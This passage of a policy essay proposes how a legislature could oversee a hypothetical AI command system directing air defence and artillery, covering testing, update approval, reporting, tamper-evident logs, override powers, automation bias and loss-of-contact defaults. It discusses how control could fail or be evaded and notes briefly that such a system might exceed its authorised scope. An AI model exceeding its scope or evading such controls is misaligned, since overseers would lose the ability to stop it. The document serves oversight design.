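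The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, according to another GAO review, reported in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes left the list for harmless reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for fielding new equipment, and the office's staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid testing required by law. A command system made mostly of software would be a natural candidate for a fast route. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts.

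Hegseth defends the cuts by arguing that the office had redundant functions that delayed weapons deliveries, and that soldiers face more danger when new equipment arrives late. He describes this as accepting more "acquisition risk" to reduce "operational risk". The argument can hold for a better radio or a cheaper drone, which troops can stop using if it performs badly. It is much less persuasive for a command system, where one fault can affect every battery in the region.

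In 2026 the office also took its annual reports off its public website, although the law requires it to publish them. A defence official explained that adversaries could use AI to profile American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold the exact conditions in which a radar fails, but it does not explain why the public should not know whether a system passed its tests.

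Congress could restore the office's staff, or it could pay for a second group of testers who report directly to a joint committee. The second option fits the Supreme Court's rulings as long as the testers only investigate and advise. It would probably be slower to set up, because the group would need clearances, classified computers and engineers whom the AI companies also want to hire.

### When an update needs a new vote

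The draft remit authorises only one version of the software. But a command system will need frequent updates, and members cannot vote on all of them. The law should require a new vote only when an update makes the evidence behind the original vote largely irrelevant.

| Change | Before it takes effect |
| --- | --- |
| Security patch that leaves every test decision the same | Engineers record it |
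| Retraining the software that recognises launchers | New tests and a new certificate |
| New sensor | New tests, legal review and certificate |
| Different underlying model, even under the same product name | New vote |
| Weapon or target class outside the remit | New vote |
| Tested failure rate above the figure members accepted | New vote |

Testers can measure the effect of an update by running the old and new versions on the same scenarios and counting the decisions that differ. The statute might require a new certificate if more than 1 decision in 1,000 changes, which would be two a day for a system that makes 2,000 decisions a day. Testers should compare each update with the version that members approved rather than the previous one. Otherwise ten updates could each change just under 1 decision in 1,000, and together change almost 1 in 100, without requiring a new certificate.

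An update's effects should be judged by their seriousness as well as their number. An update that changes a single decision, so that the system fires at an ambulance, matters more than one that reorders a hundred interceptions. The statute should therefore require a new certificate whenever an update makes the system strike a ground target that the approved version would not have struck.

Software that keeps learning from its own operations would in effect become a new version every day. The simplest rule is to forbid learning during use. The system could still collect data, and engineers could use that data to train the next version, which would then go through the tests.

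Waiting for approval to install an urgent software correction can also kill people. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi missile because a small timing error had built up in its software over about 100 hours of continuous running. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The army had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the next day. A statute should therefore let a commander install an urgent correction at once, provided that it does not widen what the system may attack. The permission should lapse after perhaps 14 days unless the test director certifies the new version.

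## Keeping the oversight body informed

Test results and certificates describe the regional defence system as it was before anyone relied on it. Once it is running, members need to know what it attacks, how often it breaks its limits and whether officers have changed its parameters. US law requires the executive to tell Congress about some military and intelligence operations. But Congress wrote those notification duties for operations that people plan one at a time, so they are poorly suited to a system that makes 2,000 engagement decisions a day.

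### What the executive must already report

| What the executive must report | To whom | Deadline | Decisions the invented system makes in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Normally before it starts | None |
| Sensitive military operation | Defence committees | 48 hours after the operation | 4,000 |
| Waiver of the Pentagon's senior review | Defence committees | 30 days after the waiver | 60,000 |
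| Cyber operations in general | Defence committees | Every quarter | About 180,000 |
| Approvals of lethal autonomous weapons | Defence committees | Every year | 730,000 |

The 48-hour rule, in section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires the secretary of defense to send written notice of any "sensitive military operation" to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress. The term covers operations to kill or capture specific individuals, operations in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, and rescues from hostile forces. It might not cover an offensive bombardment of an enemy depot.

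The regional system would probably qualify under self-defence, but the statute does not specify where one operation ends and the next begins. If the Pentagon treated the six months of defence as one operation, its notice would be due in early July, after the authorisation had expired. If every engagement decision counted as an operation, the committees would receive 2,000 notices a day. A notification duty for a command system therefore has to define what counts as one operation.

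A prompt notice can also repeat a mistake. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Military leaders first described it as a successful strike on an Islamic State target, and the Pentagon admitted the error only on 17 September, after journalists had investigated. The 48-hour rule did not apply, because at the time it excluded operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. Congress removed that exclusion in December 2021. Even if the rule had applied, a notice sent on 31 August would probably have reported a success, so the law should also require the Pentagon to correct earlier notices.

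The U.S. Code requires a quarterly briefing on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations. The briefers describe each command's operations, the legal authority for them and the readiness of the cyber forces, and leave a classified summary sheet. Other sections require written notice within 48 hours of the riskier cyber operations outside acknowledged hostilities, and of each use of an approved cyber weapon.

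Covert-action law comes closest to what an oversight body needs. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must approve each covert action in a written "finding" and normally report it to the intelligence committees before the action begins. The president must also report significant changes, and must consider whether an activity risks loss of life or needs wider authority when deciding what is significant. With a similar duty for the regional system, members would learn when it started and when its limits expanded.

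Congress's reporting requirements for autonomous weapons cover approvals, not operations. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires an annual report listing the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, refused or exempted from review, and those they are still reviewing. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* adds legal reviews to that report. It also requires each waiver notice to explain the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last.

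These lists fill a gap, since Pentagon officials had been "tight-lipped" in public about which weapons had gone through the review (DefenseScoop, 2024). But a committee could receive every report on time and still not learn that an approved system had started hitting the wrong lorries. Command software might not appear on the lists if the Pentagon decides it is not a weapon.

### How similar operations reach different committees

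Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces, and Title 50 covers intelligence, including covert action. An operation counts as covert action if the government intends to hide its role, but the definition excludes "traditional" military activities. The CIA therefore reports a secret drone strike to the intelligence committees, while the Air Force would report a similar one to the defence committees, if it reported the strike at all. Lawyers have argued for years about the boundary between the two titles. Navy commandos carried out the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but the CIA director was in charge and described it as an operation under Title 50.

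The same split applies to cyber operations. Under the U.S. Code, the 48-hour rule for risky military cyber operations does not apply to covert action, while clandestine military operations are included in the quarterly briefing to the defence committees.

A command system could make this worse, because the same software might rank targets for an army battery and for a CIA drone. Suppose it mistakes refrigerated lorries for launchers three times under each authority. The defence and intelligence committees would each see only three of the six errors, and might attribute them to bad luck. The executive could also influence who hears about an operation by choosing which authority to conduct it under.

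Congress could fix this by tying the duty to notify to the use of the software. Any agency that used the system would report to the same joint committee, whatever legal authority the agency was acting under. The existing committees would resist, as committees usually do when they might lose jurisdiction, so the statute might have to give them copies of the reports.

### A proposal for notice within 72 hours

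*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the executive 72 hours after authorising a deployment to notify a legislative oversight body with access to classified information. The requirement would apply to systems that can start offensive cyber operations without human approval of each engagement and could affect civilian infrastructure.

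Malik and colleagues start from a framework with three levels of legal responsibility: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and whether the commander knew or should have known what it would do. They add a fourth level, democratic accountability, in which a civilian body reviews the records and publishes a finding that carries no legal penalty. They argue that criminal law leaves a gap because a commander may get no warning before an autonomous system causes harm. In 2004, appeal judges at an international tribunal held that knowing of just any risk, however low, was not enough to make a commander liable.

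The notice would confirm that the executive has established who deployed the system and who is responsible for it, and that somebody assessed proportionality. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable harm to others. The executive would keep the underlying evidence, and the oversight body would publish a redacted summary.

An official could satisfy such a duty with a page of empty assurances. Malik and colleagues would therefore let the oversight body hold closed sessions to question the people who carried out the internal review. An official can easily write that someone assessed proportionality, but it is harder for several witnesses to keep up a false account of what they weighed and who approved it. The argument is plausible, though Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody appears to have tested it in secret oversight.

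Malik and colleagues also identify an easier way to avoid the duty. If the duty applies only after the executive formally decides who is responsible, the executive can avoid it by declining to decide. To prevent this, they would make the authorisation itself trigger the notice.

The proposal has two problems when applied to the regional defence system. First, it exempts purely defensive AI, and a government would surely call this system defensive, even though its artillery can kill people across the border. A better test is whether the system can strike anything on the ground. Second, a single authorisation covers about 362,000 engagement decisions over the draft remit's six months. If an officer switches the system on immediately, it makes 6,000 of those decisions before the notice is due. Members can learn from the notice which limits the system started with, but they need later reports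 to find out what it did.

### Which legislatures could receive such a notice

Malik and colleagues compared six oversight bodies in democracies. Five have legal access to secrets and can meet behind closed doors, but the laws that grant this access often exclude the information in a 72-hour notice, which concerns a particular operation that is usually about to start or already under way.

| Oversight body | Position on notice of a particular operation |
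| --- | --- |
| US intelligence committees | Can receive notice of covert action, but this law excludes traditional military operations |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Generally, the committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is not ongoing |
| Australian Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
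| French parliamentary delegation on intelligence | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| German parliamentary oversight panel | Oversees three intelligence services, but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian Standing Committee on Defence | Has no statutory right to classified briefings |

They conclude that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the notice today. They argue that this is because governments agreed to share secrets in return for a promise that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress.

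Malik and colleagues model their reform on Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, which was not one of the six. A Canadian minister can block the committee's review of an ongoing operation by deciding that the review would be injurious, but must give reasons and must lift the block when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee at the time of authorisation. The minister could then postpone the review but not the notice. In a long war, however, the operation might not end for years, so a postponement should probably expire after 30 days unless the minister gives new reasons.

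The general finding is persuasive because it rests on the wording of statutes. The count of "at most one" is less reliable. British law also lets the committee consider a current operation if the prime minister asks it to or the agencies volunteer the information, so the British government could send the notice but would not have to. Five of the six bodies mainly oversee intelligence, so the comparison omits some relevant military oversight. For instance, the German panel scores badly, but the Bundestag itself learns the area, purpose and duration of a foreign deployment before it votes.

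Malik and colleagues scored the bodies themselves and had three copies of a language model score them separately as a check. All three copies agreed on 30 of 36 scores. Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 for whether a body can compel evidence. The copies matched the researchers' scores exactly only 53 per cent of the time, though they also found that just one body could clearly receive the notice. Copies of one model have the same training and probably share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three lawyers would be. Malik and colleagues accept that the check does not replace a second human coder.

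The error in the American part matters more. Malik and colleagues say that certain military operations fall under a 48-hour reporting rule, while cyber activity is reported only in a quarterly briefing. They overlook the separate 48-hour rules for sensitive cyber operations and cyber weapons. Congress has therefore done more than they suggest. Those rules still have gaps and apply only after the event, so there is still a case for earlier notice.

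All three of its case studies are cyber operations, and none closely resembles a machine that directs artillery. Two are by Russia and China, which have no independent legislature to notify. The third is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Malik and colleagues state that no congressional committee knew of it in advance, but a secret notice to a few leaders might have left no public trace.

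### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for legislators to supervise the executive. In "police-patrol" oversight, members and their staff regularly check a sample of an agency's work for problems. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they make it easy for others to complain, and investigate when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because patrols are expensive and mostly find nothing.

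Relying on complaints works well for late pension payments, since pensioners notice and telephone their representatives. But the family of a lorry driver killed across the border has no representative in the legislature, and may not know that a machine chose the target. Soldiers might complain about strikes that hit their own side, but they have less reason to notice other strikes. An oversight body that waited for complaints about the regional system could hear nothing for months while the system made the same mistake every day.

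Malik and colleagues describe their proposal as a mixture of alarm and patrol. The dated notice acts as the alarm, and the closed questioning that follows is a patrol with a definite starting point. They leave open whether legislators would do the work. Few votes depend on it, but a quarrel with the executive can motivate them somewhat. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disputes over the Iran war and the firing of military leaders, and sees both chambers' defence bills as partly an attempt to check the Pentagon. That interest could fade under a president the majority likes, so the statute should make some patrols compulsory.

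### Secret institutions and opaque machines

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, describes in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* two further obstacles Congress faces when national security agencies use AI. The agencies work in secret, so outsiders cannot easily see what they do, and AI systems often reach their results in ways that their own users cannot explain.

Suppose a committee learns that the regional system hit a milk lorry. Members with security clearance can read the file, but it may contain only the software's estimate that there was a 96 per cent probability the lorry was a launcher. The officer who approved the strike may know nothing more. Even an honest witness could not tell the committee whether the lorry's shape, its route or a faulty sensor caused the error.

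People also make decisions they cannot fully explain, but with software, engineers can run the same version again on the same data, change one detail and see whether the decision changes. For example, if the system fired on a lorry but no longer does so once they remove the lorry's refrigeration unit from the image, the unit was probably the cause. Engineers can run this test only if somebody kept the data and the exact software, so the legislature has to require these records before the first strike.

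Deeks has suggested that Congress borrow from covert-action law and require high-level approval and notice to committees for the riskiest national security AI. That would help with institutional secrecy, but the committees would still need engineers to help them make sense of opaque systems.

### The secrecy objection

The executive has good reasons to limit who knows about the system. A leak could help an enemy plan around the system's limits, and a notice sent during a campaign may reveal plans for the following week. Allies might also stop sharing intelligence if they expected it to reach legislators.

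Most oversight does not require the details that would help an enemy. Members can judge whether the system stays within its limits without knowing the current location of its launchers, and their staff can examine individual strikes a week or a month later, after the launchers have moved. The limits are more sensitive, but members need to know them to vote on them.

Covert-action law offers a further compromise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the president may notify only the leaders of both chambers and of the intelligence committees, usually eight people, after finding that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests make it essential to limit access. The other committee members learn that a limited notice exists and receive a general description.

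This exception would be too generous for the regional system. The president has 180 days to either inform the full committees or explain again why he will not. A limited notice on 1 January could keep most members uninformed until 30 June, the last day of the draft remit. Such notices may also be inadequate. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that observers described some as oral and often cursory, with only the committees' leaders and one or two senior staff present.

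An administration can use secrecy to keep information from Congress as well as from an enemy. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding that authorised secret missile transfers to Iran, and his administration did not tell Congress. Several months later, the CIA's director reportedly agreed to notify the Senate intelligence committee before an ongoing operation first supplied significant military equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Congress learned of the missiles in November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed the dealings with Iran. In 1991 Congress required findings to be in writing and barred them from approving actions retroactively.

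A reasonable rule for the command system would let the executive wait a few weeks before giving the oversight body operational details, if it gave written reasons for the delay. The executive would still have to tell the body without delay that the system is running, what its limits are, and whether it has broken any of them.

### Reporting 2,000 decisions a day

A committee can stay informed through totals for each category of decision, a random sample of individual cases and immediate notice of serious exceptions, since no committee could read 180,000 reports a quarter.

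A weekly table of totals could fit on two pages. For each class of target, it would give the number of engagements, the explosive used, the civilian deaths the system predicted and the best later estimate of the actual number. It would also show how long officers spent on each proposal and how many they rejected. If ground strikes doubled while enemy launches stayed constant, or if the average review time fell from two minutes to ten seconds, members would know what to ask about. The statute should fix the categories, because the Pentagon could otherwise hide a rise in doubtful strikes by merging "launchers" with "suspected launchers".

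Like the tests before authorisation, the sample should concentrate on ground strikes. A random 300 of a month's 60,000 decisions would include only about six of its 1,200 ground strikes. If staff drew all 300 from the ground strikes, and 1 per cent of those were faulty, they would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the month contained a single terrible mistake, they would have only a 25 per cent chance of drawing it. The committee's own staff should draw the sample, since officers would be strongly tempted to submit their best work.

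Immediate notices are for the events that a sample would probably miss. The Pentagon should have to tell the oversight body within 24 hours of discovering any of the following:

- a strike outside the remit or on a protected site;
- credible evidence that a strike killed many more civilians than the system predicted;
- an override that failed, or a gap in the logs;
- a change that lets the system use more force or attack more kinds of target;
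- a near miss, such as a strike on a hospital that an officer stopped at the last moment.

The deadline runs from the discovery of a mistake because evidence may take weeks to appear, as it did in Kabul. A fuller account could follow after 30 days. The categories must also be fairly narrow, because if 1 per cent of all decisions produced a notice, members would receive 20 a day and soon stop reading them.

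If the command system's software misidentifies a target, it will not trigger an automatic alarm about its own mistake. The oversight body therefore needs other sources, including humanitarian organisations, commercial satellite images and the officers on duty. Since 1976, American aviation has offered pilots limited protection from penalties if they confidentially report their own honest mistakes. Officers who supervise the command system would need similar protection.

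Congress is already considering part of this. The Senate committee's bill includes what Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a centralised incident repository, which would cover near misses as well as failures. The House version's reporting programme would follow AI problems from development through to operation, according to MeriTalk. Either could help engineers find a fault that several units had each seen once. For oversight, Congress would also have to give its own staff the right to search the records, because records that only the Pentagon can read would mainly serve its internal management.

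### Logs and technical staff

The Senate committee's bill would also require records of target selection. For the regional system, the log of each decision should contain at least the time, the software version, the sensor data, the possible targets with their probabilities, the limits the system checked and the estimate of civilian harm. It should also record what the officer saw, how long the officer took, which weapon fired and what investigators later found. If the system uses a language model, the log can include the model's explanation, but staff should not rely on it, because such explanations do not always reflect how the model produced its answer.

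Storage is not a serious obstacle. At one gigabyte per decision, the system would produce two terabytes a day and about 360 over six months, which is cheap to store by military standards. A heavily jammed battery may be unable to send its records immediately, so it should store them locally until the link returns.

Members also need to know that nobody has altered the log. A standard method is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each day's entries and the previous day's code. Any later change to an entry would change that day's code and every code after it. The military could send the oversight body one code a day, which would reveal nothing about operations. When staff gained access to the log a month later, they could recompute the codes and detect any alteration. Matching codes would not prove that the original entries were true or complete. Staff should therefore compare the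 log with other records, such as the number of shells each battery received and the number it has left.

The work needs a small permanent staff. If one full review takes two hours, 300 reviews a month take 600 hours, or about four people's time. A few engineers would have to rerun decisions and check the logs, and the committee would also want a lawyer and a weapons expert, so ten people might be enough. The staff would need security clearances, classified computers and a copy of the deployed software. Because they would only investigate and advise, the constitutional limits on committees should not be a problem.

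Senator Jay Rockefeller's experience in 2003 is a good argument for such a staff. As the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, he attended a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme and could not discuss it with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt unable to evaluate what he had heard. Any member who receives a restricted notice about the command system should be allowed to bring a cleared engineer.

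## Stopping or overruling the system

Even after a committee's engineers find out why the regional defence system keeps hitting milk lorries, somebody still has to stop it. That can mean cancelling one artillery strike or switching off the whole system in the middle of a war, and the same person should not do both. The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate would require a way for people to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour. That condition is too narrow. If the government agrees a ceasefire, the system has to stop shelling launchers even though it is working as its designers intended. The statute should let anyone who holds an override use it for any reason.

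### Five kinds of override

| Override | Effect | Time available | Who should hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block one strike | Spares one target | Seconds | Operator on duty |
| Pause a class of action | Stops, for example, all strikes on the ground | A minute or two | Commander |
| Hand command to humans | Officers choose the targets and the software only advises | Minutes to hours | Commander |
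| Narrow the remit | Removes a district, a weapon or a class of target | Hours | Standing duty panel |
| Shut down | Ends all use of force by the system | Minutes in an emergency, otherwise days | Duty panel for up to 72 hours, then the full body |

The operator must have the power to block a strike, because nobody else will see it in time. Nobody can call back an ordinary artillery shell, so the operator must block the strike before the gun fires. A drone can turn round, so the operator should be able to recall it until the last moment.

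The commander is best placed to pause a whole class of action, because the commander sees reports from every battery and can notice that three of them have hit similar lorries. Any operator should also be able to pause ground strikes for ten minutes while trying to reach the commander. At 40 ground strikes a day, a needless pause would delay fewer than one strike on average. The same power over interceptors would be dangerous, since an entire missile attack could happen within ten minutes.

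Humans can take over only some of the system's functions. Officers could check 40 ground strikes a day in 80 minutes, so a small staff could take over the ground strikes at once, but it could not take over the interceptors during a heavy attack. The staff must also stay in practice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the crash of an Air France airliner whose autopilot shut off when its speed readings became inconsistent. The crew had to fly by hand and stalled the plane. Automation has made flying much safer, but it also gives pilots less practice for the emergencies in which they must take over. Commanders could keep officers in practice by having them choose the ground targets one day a week.

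Barring the system from a district or a class of target for the rest of the war is a policy choice, so it belongs with a panel that can hear from the commander and an engineer first. The commander can tighten the system's parameters alone, but has a reason to keep a tactic that works. A shutdown leaves every town in the region exposed to attack, so the full body should have to confirm it within three days. In the United States, executive officials would have to fill both the panel and the full body, because a committee of Congress cannot hold the power to stop the system. Legislators could serve on both in some other democracies, and Germany's parliament can already recall troops.

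A capable system may also exceed its authorised scope, so every override should work through equipment that the command software does not control.

### Whether supervisors use the power they have

Armed forces have decades of experience with weapons that fire unless somebody stops them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several, including the Army's Patriot missile defence and the Navy's Aegis system. Both can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. Both have also killed people by mistake, and how those mistakes happened is directly relevant to how an override should work.

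Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its software had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, these two mistakes made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements. Patriot otherwise did well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The batteries followed a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, and their crews had learned in training to trust the software.

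The second shootdown happened after commanders had added an override. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, the batteries left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers back to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor shot down the F/A-18.

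This pause on a class of action failed because lifting it amounted to an order to shoot. The regional system should therefore discard its pending strikes whenever somebody pauses it and require a separate order to fire after the pause ends. The screen should also show plainly what will happen when an officer lifts the pause.

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such permission to be practical, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. A legislature cannot count on that, so a shutdown order should come with a plan for defending the region by other means.

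Hawley doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably. An Army general described the job to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate. The Defense Science Board was more hopeful and recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003, but according to Hawley it did not make the training much longer.

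More human control would not have saved the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the plane climbing. The crew misread the data and reported a fighter descending towards the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

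The captain also seems to have wrongly required proof that the aircraft was harmless, rather than proof that it was hostile. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff explains that the captain thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it. An override for the regional system should therefore only be able to reduce force. An officer who wants to attack a target the system has not attacked should have to use other weapons under ordinary orders, with another officer's agreement if time allows.

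Experiments give some idea of how often people go along with a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They answered, usually saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer.

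People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers on an algorithm's advice, at about 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of those who knew least and 16 per cent of those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust the system more. But these figures combine good and bad advice, so they measure how much the advice influenced people more than how often it misled them.

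The follow-up is closer to the military case. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials where the algorithm was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues put the rates at about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets were no better at accepting right advice, which both groups rejected in about 45 per cent of all trials. Some participants may have rejected it because they were confident in their first answer.

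Even at the cadets' rate of 8 per cent, officers would approve about 29 wrong ground strikes over the six months of the draft remit if the regional system proposed two such strikes a day. The true figure could easily be higher, because the cadets formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, while an officer at a command system sees the machine's proposal first. The experiment also did not test whether people step in when no alarm sounds, and failing to do so is the mistake that a supervisor of an automatic system is most likely to make.

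Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. The regional system should therefore show operators its measured error rate for current conditions beside each proposal, such as "wrong about one lorry in 20 at night".

### What a delay costs

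At 2,000 decisions a day, the system makes 500 decisions, about ten of them ground strikes, in the six hours a panel takes to act. In the week a legislature takes, it makes 14,000, including 280 ground strikes. If a fault affects one ground strike in ten, the system makes on average one wrong strike before the panel acts and 28 before the legislature does.

The commander should therefore pause the affected class of action first and let the panel deliberate afterwards. If the panel then argues for six hours, the system makes no wrong strikes in that time. Officers have to deal with about ten launchers themselves, which involves 20 minutes of checking and some slower shooting.

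People under pressure tend to look for the cause of a fault before they stop the system. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $400 million. Staff made the problem worse by removing new code from the computers where it worked properly. A commander who tried to repair the lorry-recognition software during an attack could make a similar mistake.

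A panel can act within minutes only if its members are already on duty. Filling three seats around the clock takes nine eight-hour shifts a day. The nine members of the oversight body could cover those shifts only by working every day, and legislators have other work. With a 40-hour week, the panel would need about 13 people.

### How many votes should stop the system

The full body will sometimes have to act outside its normal meetings, when some members are asleep, on aircraft or in hospital. The table gives the chance of reaching enough of the nine members if the chance of reaching each one is 80 or 50 per cent. The last column gives the chance of a false stop if all nine consider the question and each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly voting to stop.

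| Votes needed to stop | Enough available at 80 per cent | Enough available at 50 per cent | Chance of a false stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Over 99.9 per cent | 99.8 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 2 | Over 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| 3 | Over 99.9 per cent | 91 per cent | 0.06 per cent |
| 5 | 98 per cent | 50 per cent | Negligible |

An ordinary majority of five works well in peacetime, but in a crisis it could be unavailable half the time. Requiring two votes looks like the best choice for an emergency stop, because two votes are almost as easy to get as one and lead to far fewer false stops.

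The body has to reach members, and enough of them have to vote to stop the system. Suppose the system has a real fault, the body can reach each member half the time, and a member who answers votes to stop nine times in ten. Under the two-vote rule, the body then stops the system 96 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent under the five-vote rule.

The chance of at least one false stop also rises with repeated requests. If somebody asks the body to stop the system once a week for six months, always without good reason, that chance is about 29 per cent under the two-vote rule, and a false stop is almost certain under the one-vote rule.

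The body can reduce the damage by limiting what two members can do. It might let them pause ground strikes until five members vote to resume, but pause interceptors for only an hour unless five vote to extend the pause. An enemy who prevented the body from meeting could then keep the artillery from firing, but could not keep the region undefended for long.

All these figures are correct only if members are unavailable, or mistaken, independently of one another, which is not the case in an attack. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a cyberattack or a power cut isolates all nine members at once, the chance of reaching two of them cannot exceed 90 per cent, and appointing 20 more members on the same telephone network would not raise that limit.

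Coercion or deception can sway many votes at once. A president who can dismiss every member of a nine-member committee can pressure all nine together. A convincing fake video of a massacre could lead all nine to vote for a stop, so the chance of a false stop would be roughly the chance that the video fools them. An enemy who wants the system off might need to bribe or kidnap only two people.

Committee members should live in different cities, use at least two separate communication networks and have deputies elsewhere. They should have access to raw sensor data as well as the military's summary. Each should also have a duress code, a normal-sounding phrase they can use to tell the duty officer that somebody is forcing them to vote.

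### The two-person rule

Nuclear forces already have rules about who must agree before a weapon fires. Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In an American missile control centre, two officers must confirm that an order is authentic and then turn their keys together, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both.

Under the two-person rule, one officer who will not turn a key can stop that crew from launching. Overrides should likewise make it easier to stop the system than to let it proceed. One operator should be able to block a strike, but two people from different offices should have to agree before anyone restarts ground strikes, adds a target class or disables an override. Requiring two signatures to stop the system is justified only for shutdowns and long pauses of the interceptors, which can also kill people.

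The two-person rule does not apply to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The two officers in the control centre check only that the order is real, so the rule protects against a rogue officer but not against a reckless president. The regional system would have the same weakness if both signatories took orders from the same general.

Nuclear procedures also cover only one or two enormous decisions, so the country can keep trained crews on standby for decades. A command system makes too many decisions to staff each one this way, but the military could apply the rule to changes in the system's limits, which might happen a few times a week.

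### When the system loses contact

Radio links fail in war, often because the enemy is jamming them. The remit has to specify what the system does when officers can no longer reach it.

| Default | If the enemy is jamming a sound system | If the software is faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | The enemy gains little | Nobody can correct it before the remit expires |
| Defend only | Launchers can fire again without the system striking back | Ground strikes stop, but interceptors may still hit the wrong aircraft |
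| Stop | The region loses its automated defence | The harm ends |

If the system stopped completely whenever it lost contact, an enemy could shut it down by jamming its communications. Letting it continue is worse if something has gone wrong, because under the draft remit a system that lost contact on the first day could keep firing for six months.

Defending only is the best of the three options for this system, but it can still do harm. In 2003, Patriot, a defensive weapon, shot down two aircraft that it had misidentified as missiles. While the system is out of contact, it should therefore fire only in airspace that the military has closed to friendly and civilian aircraft. If contact does not return within perhaps 12 hours, the system should stop unless an officer at the battery takes command.

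The system should not switch to defence as soon as the link is interrupted. If it waits 30 seconds, it makes fewer than one further decision on average in that time, but about 25 in a heavy attack. For ground strikes there should be no wait, because a short delay to a strike seldom matters.

Jamming can also block the order to stop. Engineers usually solve this with a permission that expires. Headquarters sends a coded signal every few minutes, and the system may strike ground targets only while the latest signal is valid. If each signal lasts ten minutes, a faulty system that loses contact makes fewer than one further ground strike on average. An enemy who jams the signal therefore stops the artillery once the last permission expires.

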